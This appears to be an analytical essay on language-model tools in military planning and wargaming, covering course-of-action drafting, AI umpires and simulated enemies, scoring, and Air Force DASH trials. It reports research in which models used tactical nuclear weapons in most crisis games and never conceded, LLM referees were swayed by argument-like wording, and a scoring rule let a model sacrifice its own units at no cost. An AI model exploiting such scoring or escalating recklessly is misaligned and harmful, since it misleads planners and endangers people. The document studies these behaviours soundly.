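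Besides inventing control measures and getting travel times wrong, the Fort Polk brigade's tools gave units incorrect designations and inverted the phase lines, the lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate movement. In their Modern War Institute article, the three officers call the problem "hidden confidence" because the text gives no sign of which parts are wrong. Their section chiefs caught the errors by checking everything, which gets harder if a tool produces ten plans in the time a staff needs to check one.

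Language models may leave out facts more often than they invent them, though invention is their best-known fault. In their test of mission analysis, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found far more missing items than false ones. A course of action can have the same problem. For example, a model might write a detailed airlift plan for the island that contains no false statements but leaves out the fuel the aircraft need for the flight home.

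Plans can also break limits stated in the prompt. Huang and colleagues warn of conflicting actions, overcommitted resources and impossible manoeuvres, especially when the prompt is long and has many constraints. A plan might assign four transport aircraft to the island's airlift on its second page and the same four to evacuating patients in its medical annex, with each passage looking reasonable by itself. An optimiser with a constraint on aircraft numbers could not make this mistake, but a language model has to keep track of the aircraft across the whole document.

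Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) ran into several faults when they tried to adapt a commercial product, Palantir's AIP platform, to develop courses of action for a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. They gave a model extra training on manuals and other military documents, then tested it on scenarios that senior military professionals had written. Their study, *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, is in Dakota State University's repository.

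The tool showed promise in some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent answers and was hard to connect to other systems. Its most notable weakness was graphics, which is a serious problem for a battalion because part of its plan is drawn on a map. The extra training on manuals evidently did not fix the problems with data; a model can define a phase line correctly and still put one in the wrong place.

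Inconsistent answers are a problem for planners. If a model recommends an airlift in the morning and a convoy in the afternoon, given the same documents, planners cannot treat either answer as the result of weighing the evidence. They could, however, use the variation by asking several times and comparing the reasons the model gives.

Geography has been a problem throughout this work. The satellite image did not improve COA-GPT's plans, and Huang and colleagues' team of agents did worst without its route-finding agent. Colonel Ryan Bell, the commander of the Fort Polk brigade, told reporters that he kept AI out of course-of-action development because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. He still thought AI could help test courses of action that people had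 developed.

Bell's own officers justify the same rule differently. They write that developing a course of action means deciding where to concentrate forces and what risk to accept, which are the commander's responsibility. Their plans officer talked through one finished concept for about twenty minutes, and thirty minutes later a tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. Scale AI wants nearly the reverse. It says language models already handle planning paperwork easily and that Thunderforge should help with the harder steps, including courses of action. Better models or mapping software could resolve Bell's objection but not his officers', though a commander could accept the officers' argument and still want a machine to suggest a few possibilities first.

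The last common fault is a set of options that differ in wording but share one idea. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes a demonstration in which an analyst asks a chatbot for ways to respond to what may be an enemy armoured battalion, and it offers an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team. These options use different forces and carry different risks, so a staff might well call them distinguishable. But all three use force against the battalion, and none blocks its route or tries to deter it from moving. A company's demonstration cannot show how often this happens in practice.

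For the island, a model might propose Operation Northern Shield, Operation Steady Lifeline and a "distributed maritime resupply concept". A planner who listed only what each plan did might find that all three were convoys.

### Retrieval, solvers and simulators

The usual remedy for invented facts is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt. The model can then take the smaller port's capacity from a survey instead of producing a plausible number. But retrieval cannot find a fact that is missing from the collection, such as the broken crane. It may also return last year's survey along with last week's, and the model may use either.

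A language model can hand calculations about constraints to a solver of the kind that schedules convoys. The model translates the plan into variables and limits, the solver finds a schedule or proves that none exists, and the model explains the result in prose. The main risk is then an error in the translation. If the model enters the port's 600 tonnes as a limit for each ship instead of each day, the solver will return a schedule that satisfies the wrong limit. Planners should therefore read the list of limits before the plan. The list is usually shorter, and an experienced logistics officer would notice such a mistake at once.

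Mapping software can do the same for distance. Suppose a straight line from the mainland to the island measures 240 nautical miles but crosses a headland, and the route around it is 330. At 12 knots, the voyage takes 27.5 hours instead of 20. A model that used the straight line would predict the ships' arrival seven and a half hours too early, possibly in daylight instead of darkness. A route program with coastline data would correct this before anyone saw the plan.

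Simulators can reveal problems that appear only as events unfold. Each group of freighters may fit the port's schedule, but one late departure could make two groups arrive together, leaving half the ships waiting offshore within reach of the patrol boats. An agent can read that result, reschedule a departure and run the simulation again. Repeating this many times also fits the plans to whatever the simulator rewards. Under COA-GPT's scoring system, for example, a model could sacrifice one of its own units for every enemy unit it destroyed without lowering its score.

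Checks like these can make unusual options less likely to survive. A solver can confirm a convoy's tonnage and a simulator can estimate its losses, but neither can confirm that the adversary will let a relief ship through. If the checking agent returns every unconfirmed claim for repair, the drafting agent may keep revising the corridor plan, adding escorts and a sailing schedule, until it becomes another convoy plan. A designer could prevent this by having the checker mark such claims as "cannot be tested here" instead of as failures, and pass them to a planner. In the island case, the planner could then call the diplomat about the corridor.

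## Simulating, scoring and ranking the options

A plan that passes every check on fuel, port space and timing can still fail once the enemy responds. Staffs therefore wargame their courses of action and compare the results. Park and colleagues' proposed planning system automates both steps, so a commander could receive a ranking without watching any of the wargaming. The ranking depends on how the outcome of each clash was decided, how the simulated enemy behaved, and which criteria counted most.

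### Action, reaction and counteraction

In each turn of a wargame, the friendly side acts, the enemy reacts, and the friendly side counters. In the island example, a group of freighters enters the northern strait, patrol boats leave harbour to block it, and the escorts either push through or turn the freighters south. An umpire decides how many ships got through and how late they were, and the next turn starts from that result.

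Umpires can decide the results of a game by rules, by their own judgement, or by a mix of both. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) traces this choice back to the 1820s, when umpires used tables and dice. By the 1870s many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. The US Naval War College now calls a game "rigid" if rules and data determine each result, "free" if the umpire's professional judgement does, and "semi-rigid" if the rules produce a result that the lead umpire may change.

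A human staff may have time to play each plan only once, while a computer can play it a thousand times, changing the weather, the date a crane fails, or the hour the patrol boats sail. Suppose a convoy lands 600 tonnes a day in 800 runs, but only 100 tonnes a day in the other 200, when the patrol boats close the strait. It averages 500 tonnes a day, although no run produces that amount. An airlift with six aircraft lands 480 tonnes a day in every run. If the island's hospitals and water plant need at least 400 tonnes a day, the airlift is the safer plan, but a ranking by averages would put it second.

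### Simulators and language models

Two different kinds of software can produce these results. One is a physics-based simulator, which calculates them from equations and tables of data such as a ship's speed, a radar's range and the hours a port needs to unload a freighter. An engineer can trace a surprising result back to the input that caused it. Wrong inputs can still make the results wrong, and the simulator has no equation for whether a patrol-boat captain will fire on a relief ship.

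A language model can act as the umpire, reading a description of a move and writing what happened, or as the enemy, choosing the next move. In either role, it can handle moves that nobody wrote a rule for. If the enemy offered to let the freighters through in return for inspecting their cargo, a model could continue the game from there. But when a model writes that the convoy lost two ships, it may not have calculated the losses.

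Some designs separate the simulation from the language model's analysis. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, used a simulator to run five versions of a battle ten times each. The simulator calculated the performance figures. A language model then analysed the data, called other software for further calculations, and wrote a report with recommendations in one to five minutes. Human raters preferred these reports to ones that a model wrote in a single step. The raters scored accuracy, completeness, usefulness and layout, so the test does not show whether the simulated battles resembled real ones. Ten runs of each version are too few to give a precise success rate, as were the patrol boats' ten gatherings in the strait.

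Epstein measured the effect of letting a language model make the rulings. The test used 378 moves from nine games of an exercise about an AI security incident. For each move, a player claimed a probability of success, the umpire set a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the moves and die rolls fixed and changed only the umpire. In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll gained 2, so the move succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same move failed.

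When the same model ruled freely on all the moves a second time, 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes changed. Under the semi-rigid method, in which the model started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, only 3 to 6 per cent changed. Rerunning a wargame with 20 such rulings would therefore change about three under free judgement and about one under the semi-rigid method. Success rates can hide such changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279. A staff that looked only at the totals could miss a reversed ruling that decided whether the convoy got through.

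An umpire's rulings can be consistent and still wrong, and Epstein did not test which rulings were right. That question came up when the US Army tried a language model as an umpire.

### The staff-college wargame

Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College that tested two courses of action, with a model comparable to GPT-4.1 as umpire. The experimenters, an instructor and two students, told the model to be impartial and gave it doctrine manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' forces.

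For the first course of action, the staff's prompts described every friendly action in detail. The umpire's rulings consistently favoured the friendly side, and people often had to correct them. For the second, the experimenters ran two copies of the umpire in parallel, giving one a similarly detailed prompt and the other only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the results from the shorter prompt far more realistic.

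The experimenters think that too much detail constrained the model's reasoning, but the long list of well-coordinated friendly actions may instead have biased it towards the friendly side. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 language models as referees in a tabletop role-playing game and found that players could sway their rulings through wording alone. Phrasing that imitated logical argument worked best, and newer models were not reliably harder to sway. If the detailed prompts had a similar effect, the remedy is to describe the enemy's plan just as fully, whereas the experimenters' explanation favours shortening the description of the friendly plan. Giving both sides equally detailed prompts would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but the experimenters report no such test.

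The most interesting dispute came in the third turn, when a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down a defending force of more than five companies. The model's ruling left the battalion with 75 per cent of its combat power and the enemy with 40 per cent, which the staff thought far too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the model's answer cited artillery, attack aircraft and helicopters, all fully available in the scenario. The staff had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have only a marginal effect. The experimenters then reran the turn with weaker support.

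| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The experimenters write that this proved the model's initial logic sound, but the reruns show only that its rulings responded to fire support in the right direction, since the figures fall in a sensible order. An umpire that put every figure 20 points too high would produce the same order. The experimenters also give only one result for each combination, so a difference of 5 points could be chance. They needed an outside standard to check the 75 per cent figure itself, such as records of similar battles or a separate combat simulation.

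They were also inconsistent about how far to trust the staff's instincts. They judged the shorter prompts better because the staff found the results realistic, but trusted the model instead when the staff found a result unrealistic.

The exercise exposed the hidden assumption, which was useful whoever was right about the 75 per cent. Aircraft that are nominally available may be grounded by weather or busy elsewhere. Once the staff had noticed the disagreement, they could ask how much air support the battalion would actually get. The island's planners might make a similar discovery if an umpire counted six frigates as escorts while the staff had assumed, without saying so, that three would stay behind to guard another coast.

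### Language models as the enemy

A simulated enemy is harder to check than an umpire because its moves depend on intentions, which can't be looked up in a reference table. Most research on language models in this role uses crisis games, in which the models play national leaders and choose actions from a menu.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran one of the first such studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Elbaum and Panter describe its design and repeat part of it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). In each run, one model played all eight countries, choosing over 14 simulated days from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models showed some early escalation, and their jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control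 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and that violent or nuclear escalation was rare.

Newer models escalated much further in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing.

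The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that chose the more escalatory action in a turn generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game, so making a concession was usually a way to lose. But the rules can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently across scenarios with the same rules. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. No people played the game for comparison.

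Models choose nuclear use far less often when they answer single questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to variations on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, models chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent.

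These results are less contradictory than they look. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. The remaining gap probably comes from Payne's rules and scenarios, the different models, and the way each side's escalation provoked the other.

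Other experiments confirm that the set-up strongly affects the outcome. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games played by four models. War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic games, 81 per cent of games with more countries, and 43 per cent of games where the players could communicate. When the models knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. Military plans ordinarily include deadlines, so a staff could make its simulated enemy more aggressive simply by including one.

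The wording of a scenario and the language a model reasons in can also affect what it recommends. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a dispute over Greenland, the share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent when the scenario emphasised coercion, with all eight models moving in the same direction. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found, in Jensen and colleagues' summary, that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

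In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the country a model was advising affected its answers more than added sentences about existential threats and nuclear strikes did. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. This difference may not be a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good simulated enemy should reflect them. The inconsistency between runs is harder to defend. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions, and for 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

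Elbaum and Panter think such findings have caused too much alarm. When they added an instruction of fewer than 50 words telling a small model from the French company Mistral to consider ways to de-escalate, the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Both changes are easy for a staff to make. However, the experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave up everything it wanted could have scored well. A model changed to escalate less may also play the enemy badly in a wargame, which needs an opponent that behaves like the real adversary.

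It is also unclear whether the models behave much like people. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same US-China crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to language models simulating such teams. The teams advised the American president after a confrontation near Taiwan, with 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, while the more advanced GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for 10 and 9.

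The simulated discussions were a bigger problem. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" among the imaginary team members, whose choices did not change significantly even when the prompt made them all pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A staff could not use a model with this weakness to see how a cautious admiral and a reckless one would respond differently to the same convoy. The models are now old, and Payne's players did show distinct styles, but those styles depended largely on which model was used. Nobody has shown that a current model can reliably imitate a particular commander.

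These differences could decide whether the relief corridor succeeds. It would fail every time against an opponent like those in Payne's games, which never made a concession, but another opponent might agree to it every time. Even a model's record in one game is a poor guide to how it will play another. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, a Claude Sonnet model started no wars in the basic games, but in Payne's tournament Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games.

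The menu can also exclude a negotiated solution. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions. A simulated adversary would need the same kind of option to offer to let food through after inspecting the ships. The planners should therefore let the simulated enemy propose terms and test the corridor against several opponents with different instructions. If the result changes with the opponent, they learn which assumption about the adversary to check, but not how likely the adversary is to agree.

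### Who sets the weights

After the wargame, the staff turns the results into scores. In the simplest method, it scores each plan on every criterion, multiplies each score by a weight for that criterion's importance, and adds up the results. The total for a plan is:

*total = (speed weight × speed) + (safety weight × safety) + (sustainability weight × sustainability)*

Suppose the island's planners score three plans from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. "Sustainability" means how well a plan can keep supplies arriving for the full 60 days. The last two columns use different weights for speed, safety and sustainability, in that order.

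| Plan | Speed | Safety | Sustainability | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Airlift | 5 | 4 | 1 | **3.9** | 2.7 |
| Relief corridor | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.3 | **3.9** |

With the first set of weights, the airlift gets 2.5 points for speed, 1.2 for safety and 0.2 for sustainability, and its total of 3.9 puts it first. With the second set, the airlift comes last and the corridor comes first, even though the facts about the plans are the same.

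The convoy can also win, scoring 3.8 against 3.3 for the corridor and 2.9 for the airlift, if safety counts for only 0.1, speed for 0.4 and sustainability for 0.5. Whoever sets the weights can therefore make any of the three options win. But no set of weights can make a plan win if another plan is better on every criterion. For example, a slower, more dangerous convoy that also carried less cargo would always score below the original one.

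The ranking also depends on the individual scores. The corridor's 5 for safety is justified only if the adversary keeps its word. If a sceptical officer lowers it to 3, the corridor's total under the second set of weights falls from 3.9 to 3.3, and the convoy ranks first by 0.1 points. When the totals are this close, planners should discuss the adversary's reliability rather than treat the ranking as final.

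Adding up the scores can also hide a fatal weakness. The airlift ranks first under the first set of weights although it gets the lowest possible score for sustainability. If that score of 1 means the aircraft will wear out after three weeks, the airlift fails the mission however fast it is. The staff can prevent this by setting a minimum score for each criterion before calculating totals, much as it already screens out infeasible plans.

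Because the commander issues the criteria before the comparison, the staff can't easily adjust them to suit a preferred option. Software could weaken this safeguard if it proposed the weights and calculated the ranking in the same step. It could also help by showing the weights at which the ranking changes, which a commander can argue with more easily than a score of 3.9. If the weight for safety stays at 0.3, the airlift ranks first when the weight for speed is above 0.4, and the corridor ranks first when it is below.

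### War as a set of numbers

Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army doubts that such scores can capture what matters in war. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), he compares COA-GPT's points for destroyed units with the "body count" of the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, brought management methods from Ford to the Pentagon, and the number of enemy dead became a measure of progress. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors. Even an accurate count could not have measured how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting.

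Gallitelli argues that COA-GPT's scoring could repeat the mistake by favouring plans that destroy many enemy units over plans that go around them. The scoring also leaves out civilian attitudes, long-term consequences, and what Clausewitz called friction, the accidents and confusion that upset plans. On the island, a convoy that sank ten patrol boats might score very well but start the wider war the allies wanted to avoid.

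The comparison with Vietnam is imperfect because a simulator counts losses itself, so no unit can falsify them, although planners could still choose inputs that favour their plan. Designers can also include some of the missing factors. Park and colleagues point to small-unit simulations that account for leadership, morale and training. But somebody has to assign a number to a crew's morale, and a guess that looks precise may mislead people more than obviously leaving morale out.

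Gallitelli calls numbers indispensable for working out what forces a task requires, but warns against using them to predict how a battle will end. By that standard, the planners can rely on the calculation that the airlift needs 25 landings a day, but should be wary of a claim that the convoy has an 83 per cent chance of success. Gallitelli recommends that future versions of COA-GPT give ranges and levels of confidence with their scores.

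The best reply to his warning is that people can inspect an explicit score. Gallitelli could criticise COA-GPT's points system because its designers had published it. An officer who chooses the convoy by instinct is also weighing speed against safety, but nobody else can see the weights. Epstein similarly recommends that each evaluation by an AI umpire include the method the umpire followed and how often it contradicted itself on a second run.

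Letting people inspect the scoring criteria helps only if someone acts on what they find. Gallitelli cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success. The officers who had to report it knew its weaknesses, but the Pentagon kept using it. The island's planners would need permission to see the criteria and the authority to remove misleading ones.

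## Trials of AI tools against human planners

A ranking only compares plans with one another. Finding out whether the staff would have planned better without the software requires a trial in which people and tools work on the same problems. The best-known trials are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which began in Las Vegas in April 2025. In the third sprint, 97 per cent of the best AI tool's courses of action were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those from human teams.

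### How the Air Force set up the trials

An Air Force model divides command and control into 52 decisions in four areas, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. One area is battle planning, and another is battle management, which means directing forces during a fight. All the DASH trials belong to battle management, and each of the three trials in 2025 covered one of its 13 decisions.

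Four companies took part in the first trial and six in each of the others, always alongside a team of Air Force programmers. They had a week or two to write a tool and improve it with advice from air battle managers, who make these decisions in real operations.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first trial. Crews worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software. With the software, their average decision time was a seventh as long. Because the crews always used the software second, practice could explain some of the gain, though probably not most of it.

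| Trial | Task | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, allowed and desirable | Baseline | Three times as many valid solutions; errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose the weapon or unit to use | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds; errors officially on par with people's |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build a course of action | 48% viable, in about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, in under a minute |

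### Six thousand answers to twenty problems

In DASH-2 the tools matched targets with "effectors", meaning anything that can produce the desired effect. These included aircraft, Army air-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Each tool read the incoming tasks and gave the crew a ranked list of options, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

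*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, a press release by Henley, gives the official results. The tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

Officials have given different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, put it at sixteenfold. Major General Robert Claude, another member of the team, said the AI produced 10 options in eight seconds, while human planners produced three in 16 minutes. By his figures, the AI delivered its set of options 120 times faster, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference per option. The tools were clearly much faster, but the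 multiples are not comparable because neither officer explained exactly what he was timing.

The software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", according to the press release. A few days later, General Claude told reporters that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable COAs". Both statements can be true, because a tool can match people's error rate and still propose plans that would fail. If people and tools each got 30 per cent of their options wrong, about one of three human options would be bad, compared with 90 of 300 machine options.

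The mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gives the example of a tool choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. The tool failed to account for the weather, which is an omission rather than a hallucination. He blamed it partly on the two-week limit for writing the code.

One vendor's recommendations were about 70 per cent valid, and Ohlund said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised that above 90. By that estimate, one flaw caused more than two-thirds of the tool's errors. Programmers can correct many mistakes at once when they share a cause, but a long list of options then offers a crew little protection, because the same flaw can affect many of them. A tool that ignores cloud, for example, could fill the top of its list with infrared weapons.

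At one minute each, checking 300 options for a single problem would take a person five hours. A crew would read only the first few, so the accuracy of those options matters far more than that of the whole list. The published results do not include a separate accuracy figure for them.

### The best tool and the average human plan

The task in DASH-3 was to produce complete courses of action. Some problems were routine for the Air Force, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, and that the organisers saw no hallucinations.

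The 97 per cent is one tool's score, and the Air Force did not publish the others' scores or the number of plans it assessed. Singling out the best scorer after a trial tends to exaggerate how good it is. If seven tools each had an 85 per cent chance of getting any given plan right, and each made 30 plans, the best would score about 93 per cent on average through luck alone. Luck on that scale cannot explain a gap of 49 points, but it is a reason to expect a somewhat lower score from the same tool next time.

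The winning company had also prepared its data carefully. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said the company had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools did not. The trial therefore tested memory as well as planning. A well-organised reference table might have helped a human team close some of the gap, but the Air Force reports no such comparison.

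The conditions were hard on the people in other ways. Real command networks and weapons data are classified, and approving new software for them can take months, so the organisers used unclassified substitutes that the participants did not know. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put everyone under stress and gave them an hour to solve the problems. The software had not been used on this material before either, as Breaking Defense notes, but its developers could adapt it to the briefing in advance.

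The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people announced effects such as airfield closures. Weather was the factor missing from General Claude's DASH-2 example, so a high score in DASH-3 is weak evidence that the tools had overcome that fault.

Even so, a prototype did far better than people at a task with many constraints and very little time, and models have improved considerably since 2025. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who began as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use or able to replace them.

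A commander also does not need every option to work. If each human plan has an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, a set of three will contain at least one viable plan 86 per cent of the time. The staff must then identify a viable plan, which takes more work than when nearly all the plans are viable. The figures also compare tools alone with people alone, whereas in a real staff officers would work with the tools. An officer might catch the tool's few errors or might replace a sound plan with a worse one, and the published DASH-3 figures do not show which happens more often.

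### The claim that planning is 36 per cent faster

A separate claim has been linked to Thunderforge, Scale AI's planning system. *Media Monitor* reports that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. It attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" but does not name the organisation, cite a report, or state that the teams used Thunderforge. The story is based on an eBook sponsored by Scale AI, whose download page does not identify the tester either. The figure therefore comes from the vendor's own material, and there is no public report to check it against.

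The download page offers to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%", but the test covered only mission analysis. If mission analysis takes a third of a staff's planning time, cutting it by 36 per cent saves 12 per cent of the total. For the island's headquarters, which has three days to plan, that would be nearly nine hours instead of about 26.

A saving of this size is plausible. It is much smaller than the DASH multiples, presumably because it covers a whole team's work, including reading and discussion, rather than only the seconds a program needs to answer. In the Army staff college's mission-analysis experiment, the AI team took 60 per cent less time than the human staff. If the organisers assigned teams at random, control groups would make this a better test than one in which every crew uses the software second. Readers would still need to know how many teams took part,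 what problem they worked on, and whether the people judging quality knew which teams had used AI.

Scale AI itself recommends, in its policy brief *Agentic Warfare*, that the Pentagon build up its capacity for third-party evaluation. *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), also from Scale AI, says that agent systems are already working in American commands but leaves the operational evidence to later papers. Publishing the test behind the 36 per cent figure would be an obvious first step.

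### What a viable plan can still lack

The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) lists what DASH-2 set out to measure: how many decision opportunities the team noticed or missed, how fast and accurate its decisions were, and how confident the operator felt. These measures are sensible for choosing a weapon quickly, but they don't cover the variety of the options, the choice of problem, or the enemy's response.

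A long list of options can contain little variety. Ten aircraft, six weapons and five departure times make 300 combinations, the same number that the most productive DASH-2 tools generated for each problem, but a campaign planner would regard all 300 as an air attack. Some of the DASH-2 lists may have been more varied. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically have sent a reconnaissance plane to investigate something, but the exercise made him consider a satellite, which would put no crew in danger. One alternative of that kind might be more useful to a planner than many new departure times.

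The people and the tools also both received a problem that someone else had defined. In DASH-2 the target was already known, and they only had to work out how to hit it. An assessor who checks viability against the briefing will miss anything the briefing left out. On the island, a convoy plan that used the smaller port's full listed capacity would be judged viable despite the broken crane.

The percentages also do not show how many plans would have beaten an enemy who adapted to them. Suppose 40 per cent of the tool's viable plans and 80 per cent of the human planners' would have done so. Out of 100 plans from each, about 39 of the tool's and 38 of the humans' would then have succeeded, even though 97 and 48 were viable. There is no evidence that the human plans would have held up better against such an enemy, and the tool's might have. Only playing the plans out against an opponent could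 settle this.

The Air Force has begun to move in that direction. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that a later DASH experiment focused on game theory, with ambiguous problems that had no perfect answer. The release gives no figures for viability or for success against an opponent.

### From an airstrike to a campaign

The Air Force treats planning as separate from battle management. In the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024), a speaker describes a model for planning with 12 functions, developed with the Navy, alongside the 13 functions for battle management. The tools in DASH have been used for the battle management functions.

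Results should carry over best to parts of a campaign that resemble the DASH problems, with known resources, clear limits and checkable answers. If the island's short runway closed for a day, rerouting the transport planes would be much like the DASH-3 problem of the damaged base. Saving 18 minutes on one such job would hardly matter to a headquarters with three days to plan, but over 100 jobs it would free 30 hours of work, which the staff could spend on the relief corridor or on finding out about the crane.

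The DASH results are a poor guide to choosing among the convoy, the airlift, the port repair and the corridor. That choice depends on how much risk the allies will accept and what they want from the adversary, and DASH did not measure how well a tool handles such questions. The human score is a similarly poor guide to how campaign planners would perform, because they have days instead of an hour, work on networks they know, and can ask a specialist about electronic warfare. They also have far more than 20 pages to remember, which could increase the software's advantage.

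Errors can also build up when each tool relies on the previous one's output. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different companies. The first identified objects, the second matched forces to them, and the third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* cites an officer whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. Ohlund's team was still analysing the data. If each tool were right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes, a chain of three would be right 91 per cent of the time, and a chain of 13 about 67 per cent. Human checks between the steps would catch some of the errors but use up some of the time saved.

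The closest thing to a trial at campaign level was at US Space Command in November 2025. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes how more than 70 leaders used AI to help develop the command's real campaign order for 2026. Four teams worked with three tools, switching to a different one on the second day, and staff checked the output. Each team took a different viewpoint, and the one that asked how other forces could support Space Command came up with the most options.

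That result may be due more to the question than to the software, because each team had a different question and all of them had AI. To separate the two effects, the command would have needed other teams to work on the same questions without AI. War on the Rocks proposes that the Pentagon choose one headquarters as a testbed for new kinds of AI-enabled staff. That headquarters could give the same campaign to two equally experienced staffs, only one of them with AI, and have the same opponent play against both plans. It could also leave a fact like the broken crane only in a harbourmaster's spreadsheet and see which staff asked about it.

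## Whether AI narrows the range of options

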